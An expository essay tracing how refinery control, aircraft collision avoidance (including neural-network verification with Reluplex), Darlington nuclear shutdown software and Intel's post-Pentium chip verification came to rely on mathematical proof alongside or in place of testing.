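Steadier temperatures make a refinery money almost entirely by letting it move its target closer to a limit. If a product must meet a quality limit 95% of the time and the errors follow a bell curve, the target has to be about 1.64 standard deviations inside the limit. On their refinery column, Richalet and colleagues cut the variance of two temperatures to a quarter, which halves the standard deviation and therefore the distance the refinery has to keep from the limit. They estimated the gain at $150,000 a year, and reported savings of $120,000 and $100,000 a year on two columns in a plastics plant.

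Shell first tried Cutler's method during a strike at its New Orleans refinery in 1973. Cutler managed the department that ran the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to Control Global, an existing computer system had already run the unit for five weeks without intervention when he decided to write a program to test his method. Cutler could approve the experiment himself, and later recalled that he "did not have to ask anyone for permission" (Cutler, 2010).

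Richalet and colleagues waited until their method had run a dozen industrial processes for more than a year before they published its principles. This more analyzable method was therefore adopted largely because of its operating record, a kind of evidence that any working technology can accumulate. They also considered letting the controller re-estimate its model continuously, but judged this seldom necessary and perhaps too risky for users. They suggested overhauling the model about once a year and having a person inspect the new one before the controller used it. By 1999 only two self-adapting versions had reached the market, which Qin and Badgwell attributed to the difficulty of adaptive control in real plants.

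### The stability proofs came later

A controller that plans only a short way ahead can steer a plant into trouble just past the end of its plan. Theorists fixed this by requiring every plan to end in a region where some simple, known controller could hold the plant, and by adding the penalty for doing so to the plan's total. After making the first move, the controller can still follow the rest of the old plan and add one move of the simple controller at the end. The best new plan can't have a higher penalty than that one, so the total falls at every step until the plant reaches its target. This total serves as the energy-like quantity in Lyapunov's method, and the proof holds as long as the model is exact.

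David Mayne and colleagues published the standard review of these results in 2000, 27 years after Shell's first application. Qin and Badgwell, who collected data from vendors in 1999, found no commercial product that made full use of the results. Engineers checked their controllers in simulation, which can't cover every combination of limits. One controller for an olefins plant had 283 inputs. If each input can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, there are about 10^135 combinations.

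Refineries had gained a method whose predictions they could calculate, but it had no guarantee for the whole system. Industrial users did not see this as a serious problem because their controllers typically acted about once a minute, with PID loops and human operators still in place. One product, DMC-plus, also switched itself off if its plan ended too far from the intended resting point.

Vendors reported more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control by 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier, and refining accounted for 67% of those they classified. The count leaves out systems that companies built for themselves, and one "application" could mean a single variable or an entire plant, so it doesn't give the share of plants using the method. Simple PID loops remain far more numerous. Otakara (2023) cites an estimate that PID made up 90% of controllers in the 1990s, when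 Japanese ethylene plants were adopting model predictive control. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) still described single PID loops as dominant in most process control. IFAC (2018), the international federation for control engineering, asked its contacts which techniques had a high impact; 91% chose PID and 62% chose model predictive control, though these are opinions rather than counts of controllers in use.

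### Doyle's missing margins

Aerospace engineers had meanwhile adopted a related method, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control. It minimises a similar objective function, but over an infinite horizon and without limits on the inputs. A Kalman filter combines the model with noisy measurements to estimate whatever the sensors do not measure directly. If the model is exact, the resulting system is stable.

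Researchers had also shown that when sensors measure everything the controller needs, the optimal design stays stable even if its inputs are only a little more than half as effective as the model assumes, or many times more effective. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose full abstract is "There are none," showed that no such safety margin is guaranteed once the Kalman filter is in the loop. John Doyle did this work in Minneapolis for Honeywell, which had built the MH-96.

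The proof is a small counterexample. The designer chooses two numbers, a penalty *q* on errors and an assumed disturbance strength σ. Write *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ), and let *m* be the true effectiveness of the control input divided by the value in the model. The system can be stable only if

*m* < 1 + 1/(*df*)

With *q* and σ both equal to 1, *df* is about 17.9, so the system becomes unstable if the input is 5.6% more effective than in the model. With both equal to 10,000, it becomes unstable if the input is just 0.01% more effective. Both controllers are optimal for their models. Designers raise *q* to get tighter control, but here that makes the design more fragile. Doyle concluded that designers had to check the margins of each LQG controller individually, as older methods had always required.

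Robust control was the theoretical answer. The designer specifies how wrong the model may be and then proves stability for every plant within that range. For a single loop, one such condition is

|*T*(ω)| × *ℓ*(ω) < 1 at every frequency ω

where *ℓ* is the largest fractional error in the model and *T* measures how strongly a signal at that frequency comes back around the closed loop. In Doyle's example with *q* and σ equal to 1, *T* is about 18 for very slow signals, so the condition tolerates an error of only one part in 18, or 5.6%. To tolerate a 50% error, the designer would have to bring *T* below 2, usually by accepting a slower response.

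Industry took up robust control less eagerly than theorists had hoped. IFAC (2019) reported with regret that only about a quarter of respondents to its survey thought robust control had had a high impact. Of the vendors in Qin and Badgwell's study, only Honeywell used estimates of model error in designing its model predictive controller. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, considered some of the academic proposals too complex for the process industries. The managers of a refinery with operators on duty may reasonably decide that a guarantee isn't worth its price.

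### From written rules to computed advice in the cockpit

Aircraft collision avoidance leaves much less time for a person to step in. TCAS II, the system on most of today's airliners, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. The basic rule estimates the time left by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. If the time left is below a set threshold and the aircraft are too close in height, further rules select the advice.

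Its intended successor, ACAS X, has been in development at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2008. The engineers no longer write the advice themselves. They write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of costs, with a very high cost for a collision and small ones for an alert or a change of advice. A computer then calculates the best advice for each situation by dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its end. For a situation *s* and advice *a*, the calculation is

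*V*(*s*) = minimum over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)]

*V*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from situation *s* onwards, *c* is the immediate cost of the advice, and *P* is the probability that *s*′ comes next. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft are closest, when the cost is known, and steps back one second at a time. It stores the results in a table, and the equipment on board looks them up.

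Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. If the collision risk without an alert is 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty for staying silent is 5, which is less than the penalty for the alert alone, so the system stays silent. If the risk is 1 in 200, the expected penalty for silence is 50. An alert that reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000 has an expected penalty of 11, 10 for the alert and 1 for the remaining risk, so the system alerts the pilots.

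It's debatable whether this made the system more analyzable. A patient engineer can read the rules of TCAS II and trace why it gave a piece of advice, whereas nobody wrote the entries in the ACAS X table by hand. But every entry follows from an explicit model and explicit costs, and a computer can recalculate or search the whole table.

According to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), the version for airliners (ACAS Xa) lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision and produces fewer unnecessary alerts, but the presentation gives no figures. A simulation done after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025 gave more specific results. An FAA official told investigators that a prototype of the helicopter version would have warned the helicopter's crew of traffic 73 seconds before impact, FlightGlobal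 reported. Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have told the pilots to climb or descend, because both are designed to suppress such advice near the ground, and better optimisation does not change that.

Because the table minimises average cost, it may also allow a very unlikely collision in order to avoid many needless alerts. Simulations weighted by probability can easily miss such a case, but trying to prove the advice safe in every situation would reveal it, because the proof would fail there.

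### How far ACAS X has replaced TCAS

The replacement has been slow. SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, had expected airlines to start installing ACAS Xa voluntarily between 2020 and 2023. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs. Yet according to Maggard, no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit by September 2023. European rules did not allow the system at the time.

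Europe approved ACAS X in March 2025, and the International Federation of Airworthiness says it is now in service and replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. But the rule change, as proposed by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, permits either system. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* also described ACAS X as optional in the United States. After the Potomac collision, members of Congress drafted a bill that would require selected aircraft to carry newer collision avoidance equipment. The bill last advanced in April 2026, according to congress.wiki (2026). The standard for the helicopter version of ACAS X was still a draft in March 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

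The reasons for the change included safety, denser air traffic, better position data and pilots' irritation at needless alerts. But TCAS II's long record of preventing collisions made it hard to argue that airlines had to remove it immediately, whatever the merits of its successor.

### A neural network in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, had a table too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes training neural networks to approximate it. The networks had to rank the possible advice in the same order as the table, so the training penalised some errors more heavily than others. The networks needed a thousandth of the storage, and in simulation the system became safer and more efficient. It also became harder to analyze, because engineers had replaced a table they could check entry by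 entry with a formula that interpolates between entries in ways nobody had specified.

To recover part of what this gave up, researchers at Stanford University developed a program, introduced in *Reluplex* (2017), that can prove statements about such networks. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear and easy for a computer to analyze. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a function in each unit that turns negative values into zero.

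To prove a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. For example, a toy network might take one input *x* between 0 and 2 and output the sum of two units, max(0, *x* − 1) and max(0, 1 − *x*). To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a solver can check each of the four on-off patterns for a violation. With only the first unit on, the output is *x* − 1, which is at most 1. With only the second on, it is 1 − *x*, which is also at most 1. The units can be both on or both off only in the borderline case *x* = 1, where the output is 0. No pattern contains a violation, so the property holds for every *x* in the range.

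Each ACAS Xu network had 300 such units, far too many for a computer to check every combination of on and off units. Reluplex starts with the linear constraints and temporarily allows ReLU outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repair isn't enough. Many units never need splitting because the linear constraints already give the answer. The team used Reluplex to verify safety properties of the prototype networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could analyze.

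*DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete, meaning that it never accepts a false property and, given enough time, always reaches an answer. But the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle undermine a proof.

The networks were also unusually well suited to verification. Their inputs were a few physical quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer could write a specification like "if the intruder is close on the left, never advise a left turn". The researchers could also compare each network with the table it was meant to reproduce. Image-recognition networks rarely have either advantage, though *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for that task. Even for ACAS Xu, a proof covers only how the network responds to its inputs, not whether the drone's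 sensors measure them correctly.

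## The Darlington reactor's shutdown software

A reactor's shutdown system makes a simpler decision than a collision avoidance system. It monitors temperatures, pressures and neutron levels, and stops the reactor when one of them leaves its safe range. In the 1980s, engineers at the Darlington nuclear station east of Toronto were the first in Canada to put that decision entirely into software. They tested the software for years, but Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, delayed the station's licence because its reviewers could not tell whether the software was correct.

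The main independent account is *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), for which Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed both sides. The regulator and its adviser were on one side, and the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, was on the other with AECL, the state-owned company that designed the reactors.

### Two independent systems

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two shutdown systems. The first drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The second injects gadolinium nitrate solution, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water that slows the neutrons down (the moderator). Each system has three channels, each with its own sensors, and shuts down the reactor when two of the three signal a shutdown, or "trip". The designers gave the two systems different makes of computer and different programming languages, so that one fault would be less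 likely to disable both.

The first system had about 7,000 lines of Fortran and the second about 13,000 lines of Pascal, with another 6,000 lines of assembler between them. When Craigen and colleagues asked for an exact count of the first system, it came to 1,362 executable lines of Fortran and 1,185 of assembler. The rest was comments. The dispute over the first system therefore concerned about 50 pages of instructions, at 50 lines to a page.

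The shutdown logic came from the Bruce station, which implemented it in specialised hardware. Ontario Hydro expected software to save about C$1 million, simplify late design changes and give operators better displays. Archinoff and Brown of Ontario Hydro later concluded that the savings and the flexibility had not materialised.

### Doubts about finished code

In 1982 the regulator had no objection in principle to software, but asked the designers to keep the system as simple as earlier ones. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers had departed from their own development plan in places. By early 1987 the regulator was warning that the software could delay the licence. Kurt Asmis, who headed the division responsible for the decision, later explained in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that this was because software tests lack the margin provided by a pressure test on a containment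 building or a boiler. He called software testing "purely anecdotal".

That claim was a little too strong for this case, because each system only had to be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time, a far less demanding target than the one for aircraft controls. By the arithmetic given earlier for failure-free tests, about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the software fails in fewer than one emergency in a thousand. But the tests would have to be realistic and the results checked reliably. When the regulator's adviser visited the station and asked to see the result of one test, he found a discrepancy. The staff were checking results by hand and were several months behind.

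In 1987 the regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario, as its adviser. He recommended rewriting the software. Experts in four other countries told the regulator there might be a serious problem, and an internal review at Ontario Hydro found that the code fell short of its original design standards. Ontario Hydro and AECL still refused to rewrite it. They argued that the existing code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety-related fault in it, and that new code could introduce new faults.

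Ontario Hydro hired Nancy Leveson, who approved of copying the hardware's logic and thought the code could be reviewed as it stood. On her advice, the company's engineers carried out a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to the program steps that could cause it. They found no error that would endanger the reactor but made 42 changes. Kelly, a retired engineer who had worked on the verification, says in the talk *Parnas Tables* that the regulator did not consider this enough. In May 1989 the parties agreed to a compromise that Parnas had proposed. Ontario Hydro and AECL would keep the code and show mathematically that it did what the requirements demanded and nothing else.

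### Parnas's inspection

The work needed three teams. One wrote the required behaviour as tables, a second derived tables from the code, and a third compared the two sets. The second team's tables, called program function tables, leave out the program's intermediate steps and show only how its outputs depend on its inputs and their earlier values.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the reactor must trip when a pressure reaches 100 units. To stop the signal flickering near the limit, it should clear only when the pressure falls below 95. The first team writes:

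| Pressure | Required trip signal |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | On |
| At least 95 but below 100 | No change |
| Below 95 | Off |

The rows must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible pressure. An English sentence such as "trip at pressures over the limit of 100" could leave readers unsure about a pressure of exactly 100, but in the table that pressure falls in exactly one row.

The programmer has meanwhile written this:

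```
margin = pressure - 100
if margin > 0 then trip = on
if margin < -5 then trip = off
```

The second team eliminates the intermediate variable. A margin above 0 means a pressure above 100, and a margin below −5 means a pressure below 95. If neither condition holds, the code leaves the signal alone. The program function table is therefore:

| Pressure | Trip signal set by the code |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | On |
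| From 95 to 100 | No change |
| Below 95 | Off |

The third team finds that the tables agree except at exactly 100, where the signal should come on but the code leaves it unchanged. If the pressure rose to 100 and stayed there, the reactor would keep running. Tests at 90, 97 and 110 would execute every line and take both branches of each "if", but they would still miss the fault.

Ontario Hydro's safety division assessed the differences, and programmers changed the code only to fix differences that could affect safety. The real tables were much larger than these. Kelly gives an example in which 34 executable lines of code needed about 21 pages of tables. The teams worked by hand and used Microsoft Excel to lay out the results. As many as 30 people worked on the verification at once, and its leader was allowed to choose from Ontario Hydro's best staff. Alan Wassyng, a consultant hired for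 six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders.

### The findings and the bill

Inspection of the first shutdown system began in August 1989, and inspection of the second ended in February 1990. In lecture slides from 2005, *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, Parnas reported 218 discrepancies at a nuclear plant, evidently Darlington, after six years of careful testing. Few of them can have been dangerous, since Craigen and colleagues record code changes for safety reasons in only "a few instances". Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that one was a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation and missed by earlier tests and reviews. The engineers at Ontario Hydro and AECL said that no safety-related problem had come to light, and Kelly lists the claim that a coding error affected safety under the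 heading "Misconceptions - Issues". None of these accounts describes the error in enough detail to show whether it affected safety.

The cost is also disputed. Craigen and colleagues put the labour at 35 person-years and the cost of verification at C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly estimates $18 million, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, but elsewhere in the same talk he says more than $30 million.

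On either estimate, the delay probably cost more. Ontario Hydro had borrowed billions to build the station and was paying C$20 million a month in interest. Craigen and colleagues estimated that the software held up the licence for at least two to three months and perhaps a year, which would come to between C$40 million and C$240 million. Ontario Hydro might have lost some of that anyway, because the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings.

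### A licence that allowed no changes

The regulator licensed full-power operation in February 1990. In its letter, it called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and asked Ontario Hydro to propose a programme to define a proper standard and then redesign the software. According to Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011), Ontario Hydro could not change the shutdown software at all until then. The regulator feared that it could not judge the safety of any change unless the whole verification was repeated.

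That condition followed from how the proof was built. The third team had compared the code with the requirements in one large step, and nothing in the program's structure confined the effects of a change to one place. The proof therefore covered only one version of the program, as a clean test record does. The regulator was willing to let that version run, but a power station operates for decades and its software has to change.

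### How the redesign made checking easier

Ontario Hydro and AECL issued a joint standard for trial use in December 1990 and revised it as they gained experience. The 1999 revision, *Standard for Software Engineering of Safety Critical Software*, requires one mathematical check of the design against the requirements and another of the code against the design. Each step is smaller than the original comparison, and a failed check locates the fault more precisely.

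Engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start. This took some persuasion, because nuclear specialists had found the tables of 1989 close to unreadable. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, recall that turning the tables sideways, so that people could read them from left to right, "worked wonders". The teams also dropped most of the special symbols and allowed phrases such as "low power setpoint is requested", each defined exactly in another table.

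The designers organised the program by information hiding, a principle Parnas had published in 1972. They listed the changes they expected and confined each one to a single module. In one example from Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, a sensor turns a temperature of 500.3 kelvin into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns that into the number 2785. One module translates 2785 back into 500 kelvin, and the other modules use only the temperature. If the station buys a different sensor, programmers need to rewrite and recheck only that module. Verifiers also proved results for ranges of constants instead of single values. If a proof covered every limit from 90 to 110, for example, engineers could raise the limit from 100 to 105 without a new proof.

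Another rule required each subprogram to read all its inputs, then do its calculations, and only then set its outputs. Otherwise, a subprogram might read a clock twice and get two different times, and a table with a single entry for the time would not describe it correctly. Code written under these rules was remarkably easy to verify. *Software tools for safety-critical software development* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2005) describes how the verifiers still rebuilt tables from the finished code by hand, as in 1989, but could now compare them with matching tables in the design.

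The teams checked the design against the requirements using PVS, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks them. It verified about 70% of more than 200 blocks, and the teams could rerun those proofs overnight after any change to the documents. The proofs that failed showed what the change had affected, information that was missing in 1990. People also did all of this work by hand, because the regulator would not rely on a tool that might miss an error. The remaining blocks involved timing and the order of execution, and people argued their correctness entirely by hand. The teams also kept testing, whereas Airbus later replaced some of its unit tests with proofs.

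Exact notation did not prevent every misunderstanding. The requirements specified how quickly some calculations had to respond to a changing input, but set no limit for others that depended on that input only indirectly. One group concluded that these could take any amount of time, and another that they allowed no delay. Both groups cited the precision of the mathematics, and the designers built something quite different from what the verifiers expected.

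Wassyng and colleagues date the whole episode from 1989 to 2002. Applying information hiding took about two years in the first round alone, even though the idea was already about twenty years old. In 1989 the regulator had followed every line. Later it approved the process in advance and then inspected slices of the finished product, which the developers could not predict.

### Whether the cost was justified

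Kelly complained that the inspection cost a fortune "with no increase in safety". He added that it examined the symbols rigorously but ignored other possible sources of error, such as the compiler and the timing. Asmis said the compiler was left out because its reliability in service was well established and testing would cover it. Parnas reported only one error in 15 years of use and change after the inspection. That is encouraging, but those years probably include the redesigned software, and emergencies that test a shutdown system are rare.

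Kelly has a strong case if the inspection is judged only by the faults it removed. But the regulator also needed grounds for a decision, and neither the tests nor the documents had provided them. Craigen and colleagues thought the regulator might not have granted a licence without the inspection.

Lawford and Wassyng instead argue that the verification was expensive because mathematics was applied to code written without it in mind, and that no other formal method would have done better on such code. Parnas likewise thought a rewrite would have shortened the verification, but Leveson and Ontario Hydro doubted that the lack of information hiding had caused the difficulties. Defenders of the redesign method are confident that it was far more economical. Wassyng and colleagues call it "much more effective", but they give no costs for the redesign, and a fair comparison would have to include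 ten years of research, new standards and duplicate checking by hand. Wassyng and Lawford concede that the methods are too costly without good tools. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the redesign made each later change much cheaper to check.

The hardware that the software had replaced was arguably the more analyzable technology. When the licence ran into trouble, Ontario Hydro considered going back to hardware, but buying the specialised equipment would have taken a year. Craigen and colleagues were sure that the utility would have abandoned the software if hardware had been practical. The regulator had its own reasons for accepting software. Asmis wrote that analogue control technology was in decline, which was also bad for safety, and that software had safety advantages his staff did not want to give up.

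Darlington therefore kept its computers, but the evidence the regulator accepted changed, and then so did the design method. These changes applied only to the shutdown systems, which have one job and are separate from the computers that run the reactor from day to day. Asmis noted in 2001 that nobody had formally inspected the software that regulates the reactor, because the techniques were too laborious for it. Some managers at Ontario Hydro and AECL also became wary of replacing other hardware with software, even where they could justify it on technical and economic grounds, because they could not predict what a licence would cost.

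## Processor arithmetic at Intel after the Pentium division bug

Intel began proving parts of its chips correct for commercial reasons, after an error in a table in the Pentium led to a $475 million recall. No regulator licenses desktop processors, so nobody could demand from Intel the kind of proof that Canada's regulator demanded at Darlington.

The Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486. Its method, SRT, is long division in base 4, except that each digit of the quotient can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If a digit is slightly too large, a later negative digit can correct it, just as three tens minus one make 29. The chip can therefore pick each digit from a rough estimate, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor to look it up in a table of 2,048 cells. In the faulty chips, five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0.

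### One failing division

Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, found the best-known failing division, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, without owning a Pentium. He built a model of Intel's divider from wrong answers that other people had posted online, and used it to predict that this division would fail. According to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, he then drove to a computer store to test it on a demonstration machine.

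The chip first scales both numbers to between 1 and 2, which gives about 1.000365 and 1.4999995. It then repeats one step:

new remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

After eight steps the remainder is about 3.9427. The correct digit is 2, so the next remainder should be

4 × (3.9427 − 2 × 1.5) = 3.771

The Pentium's table supplied a 0, so the chip subtracted nothing:

4 × (3.9427 − 0) = 15.771

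The chip could only store remainders between −8 and 8, so 15.771 wrapped around to −0.229, which is 16 too low. The chip had multiplied by 4 nine times by then, so the error was 16/4⁹, or 1/16,384, on the scale of the original remainder. Multiplying by 4,194,304 to undo the initial scaling makes the error 256. The Pentium's answer was 1.33373906 instead of 1.33382044. When Coe multiplied the Pentium's answer by the divisor, he got 4,195,579, exactly 256 too low, as he reported in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (1994).

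### Discovery and recall

Intel's testers noticed the fault in May 1994. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (Ken Shirriff, 2024). In June Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed inconsistencies in his calculations with prime numbers. He suspected his programs, the compiler and the motherboard before he blamed the chip. He told others about the fault on 30 October. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement.

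About one random division in 9 billion gave a wrong result. Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years, but IBM, which made a competing processor, suggested that one could occur every few days. The error rate depends heavily on the numbers being divided. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one in 400 of these divisions had an error of at least one part in a million.

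Shirriff considers such inputs contrived and found only one person, Nicely, who seems to have encountered the bug in real work. The recall was therefore probably out of proportion to the harm. But anyone with a faulty Pentium could reproduce Coe's example in the desktop calculator, which made the bug hard for Intel to dismiss.

### Why testing missed the fault

Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five entries into the chip's division table. When Shirriff examined the circuit under a microscope, he found 16 entries missing, 11 of which the chip never uses. The missing entries followed a boundary that someone had calculated wrongly, so a copying error is unlikely. The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing the table, but it could only confirm that the table held the values Intel intended, which were wrong.

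Measuring coverage would not have solved the problem either. Pratt pointed out that nobody will write a test for a table entry if designers believe the chip can never reach it. Random testing was more likely to find the bug. By his figures, a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would make an error about every 75 minutes, so a day of such tests on an early chip would probably have exposed the bug, provided something checked the answers.

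Before a chip is manufactured, engineers can run it only in simulation, which is far slower than the hardware. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, reported that their full-chip simulation ran at 2 or 3 cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation on a large group of servers covered no more cycles than one real chip completes in a few minutes.

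Some faults are also far too rare to find by testing real chips. A multiplication bug in the Pentium 4's design affected about one random pair of inputs in 5 × 10²⁰. A chip testing a billion random pairs a second would need about 16,000 years, on average, to hit it. Testing every input is infeasible, since an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input pairs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

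### Symbolic simulation

Intel responded with symbolic simulation, which covers all possible inputs in one run. An ordinary simulator sets each input of a circuit to 0 or 1 and calculates the output. A symbolic simulator can instead set an input to a variable, such as *a*, that stands for either value. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If its inputs are *a* and 1, the simulator gives the output as *a*. If they are *a* and *b*, the output is the formula "*a* and *b*".

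Suppose a circuit has to add two bits, *p* and *q*. The carry should be 1 when both are 1, and the sum bit should be 1 when exactly one of them is. A designer mistakenly uses an OR gate for the sum bit. One symbolic run gives the sum bit as "*p* or *q*", but the specification requires "*p* or *q*, but not both". The computer compares the two formulas and finds that they differ when both bits are 1, so the circuit would add 1 and 1 and get 3. Four ordinary tests would also have found this mistake, but the number of tests doubles with every extra input bit, while the symbolic method still needs only one run.

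The formulas may become enormous. Intel's tools store them as binary decision diagrams. Formulas with the same meaning have the same diagram, which makes them easy to compare. For multiplication, the diagrams grow exponentially with the number of bits. Engineers can keep them smaller by marking irrelevant signals as X, meaning "unknown". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X still outputs 0, so many unknowns disappear. If an X reaches a result that matters, the proof fails, so this shortcut can't make a wrong circuit pass.

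For the hardest operations, engineers split the calculation into stages and check each one separately. A multiplier, for example, forms partial products and adds them, much as a person calculates 34 × 12 as 34 × 2 plus 34 × 10. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) describes checking these stages by symbolic simulation, then using a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to show that together they multiply correctly.

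SRT division also proceeds in steps, and it works only if the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor in size, which is 4 in Coe's example. The correct step gives 3.771, but the faulty step gives 15.771. An attempt to prove that every step stays within the limit would therefore fail at the bad table entries, without anyone first having to find a pair of numbers that divides incorrectly.

### From a research project to routine use

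Intel had been paying for academic research on these methods since 1990, and in early 1995, within months of the division bug becoming public, it set up its own research group. According to O'Leary, the group finished a proof of the Pentium Pro's whole floating-point unit, which handles numbers with fractional parts, in 1997–98. By then the chip had been on sale for years, and another arithmetic bug had turned up in it.

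The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first Intel processor for which engineers used proof on a large scale during design. Bentley (2001), in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, reported more than 10,000 proofs, which the team reran as the design changed. The engineers found 7,855 logic bugs before manufacture, just over 100 of them by proof. Bentley believed that about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before manufacture. Two of those, one in multiplication and one in addition, could have led to another recall.

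| Processor | What Intel proved | What happened to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | Floating-point unit, as a one-off research project | No change |
| Pentium 4 | Floating-point and other arithmetic, some instruction decoding | Full testing continued |
| Core 2 | Almost all calculations in the execution cluster | Less testing where proofs existed |
| Core i7 | The whole execution cluster, including its control logic | Coverage-driven testing dropped |

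The execution cluster is the part of a processor core that carries out calculations. Other clusters fetch instructions, schedule them and handle memory. In coverage-driven testing, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of, then run random inputs until nearly all of those situations have occurred. They hope the inputs will also produce situations they didn't think of.

Kaivola and colleagues argued that the hope of reaching unlisted situations through testing makes it hard to replace testing gradually. Even if engineers have proved one part of a design correct, they still need to exercise it to reach those situations, so a partial proof saves little testing. If they keep all the tests and add proofs, the tests find most of the bugs first and proof looks like a poor investment. The saving comes only when proof replaces testing for a whole cluster.

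### The Core i7 and the bugs that escaped

The Core i7's execution cluster carried out over 2,700 distinct microinstructions, the small operations that a processor breaks a program's instructions into. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. The team was comparable in size to a normal testing team for a cluster, or slightly larger. Engineers still used simulation extensively for early checks and moderately for harder cases. They reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week, which took a fraction of the computing the usual tests would have needed.

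Three bugs in the cluster got past the team and into the first manufactured chips, the fewest of any cluster. Intel had to fix them before the processor was ready for production:

- The chip could signal an event wrongly when it stored the value negative infinity. The specification had marked that condition as "don't care", so the proof accepted any behaviour there.
- A core could run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. If both announced at the same moment whether they were in 64-bit mode, the cluster recorded one thread's answer for both. The team had not yet verified that piece of logic when the design went to the factory.
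- The chip reported the wrong kind of error for certain invalid memory accesses. The execution cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong.

Full-chip tests caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. In one case, the circuit and the specification both used an outdated rule from an earlier project, so they matched and the proof succeeded. The other bug was in logic that the team had not yet verified. In total, three of the five misses came from faulty specifications and two from unfinished work.

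Even this short list is useful, because records of what proof misses are rare, as Littlewood and Strigini complained. It is less useful for comparing proof with testing, because Kaivola and colleagues were assessing their own project and gave no bug counts for the other clusters. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to specify, so the low count may partly reflect the choice of cluster.

The proofs also relied on testing. To verify one cluster alone, engineers had to make assumptions about the signals it received from its neighbours. The team automatically turned each assumption into a checker that ran during full-chip simulation and reported any violation. The checkers exposed many assumptions that needed correcting, but they would have missed any violation that never occurred in simulation.

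Intel therefore changed the evidence it relied on for one part of the processor, but the devices and the way engineers designed them stayed much the same. The case differs from the Darlington redesign because, according to Kaivola and colleagues, proof often had little influence on the design. Intel was also motivated less by safety than by fear of the cost of another recall, which a 2003 estimate cited by O'Leary put at $12 billion.

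### How far the change has gone

Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) wrote in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that proving this part of the chip correct had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core and Atom processor projects for two decades. A typical execution cluster by then had over 5,000 microinstructions. For a new 16-bit number format, engineers proved even division correct in six to eight weeks, without splitting it into stages. For longer formats, division remained the hardest operation to prove.

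Other manufacturers also use proof to verify arithmetic. O'Leary lists AMD, IBM and Centaur as using similar methods, and *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* describes work on ARM's designs. The paper cites the Pentium's $475 million bug and says the industry has no tolerance for such errors.

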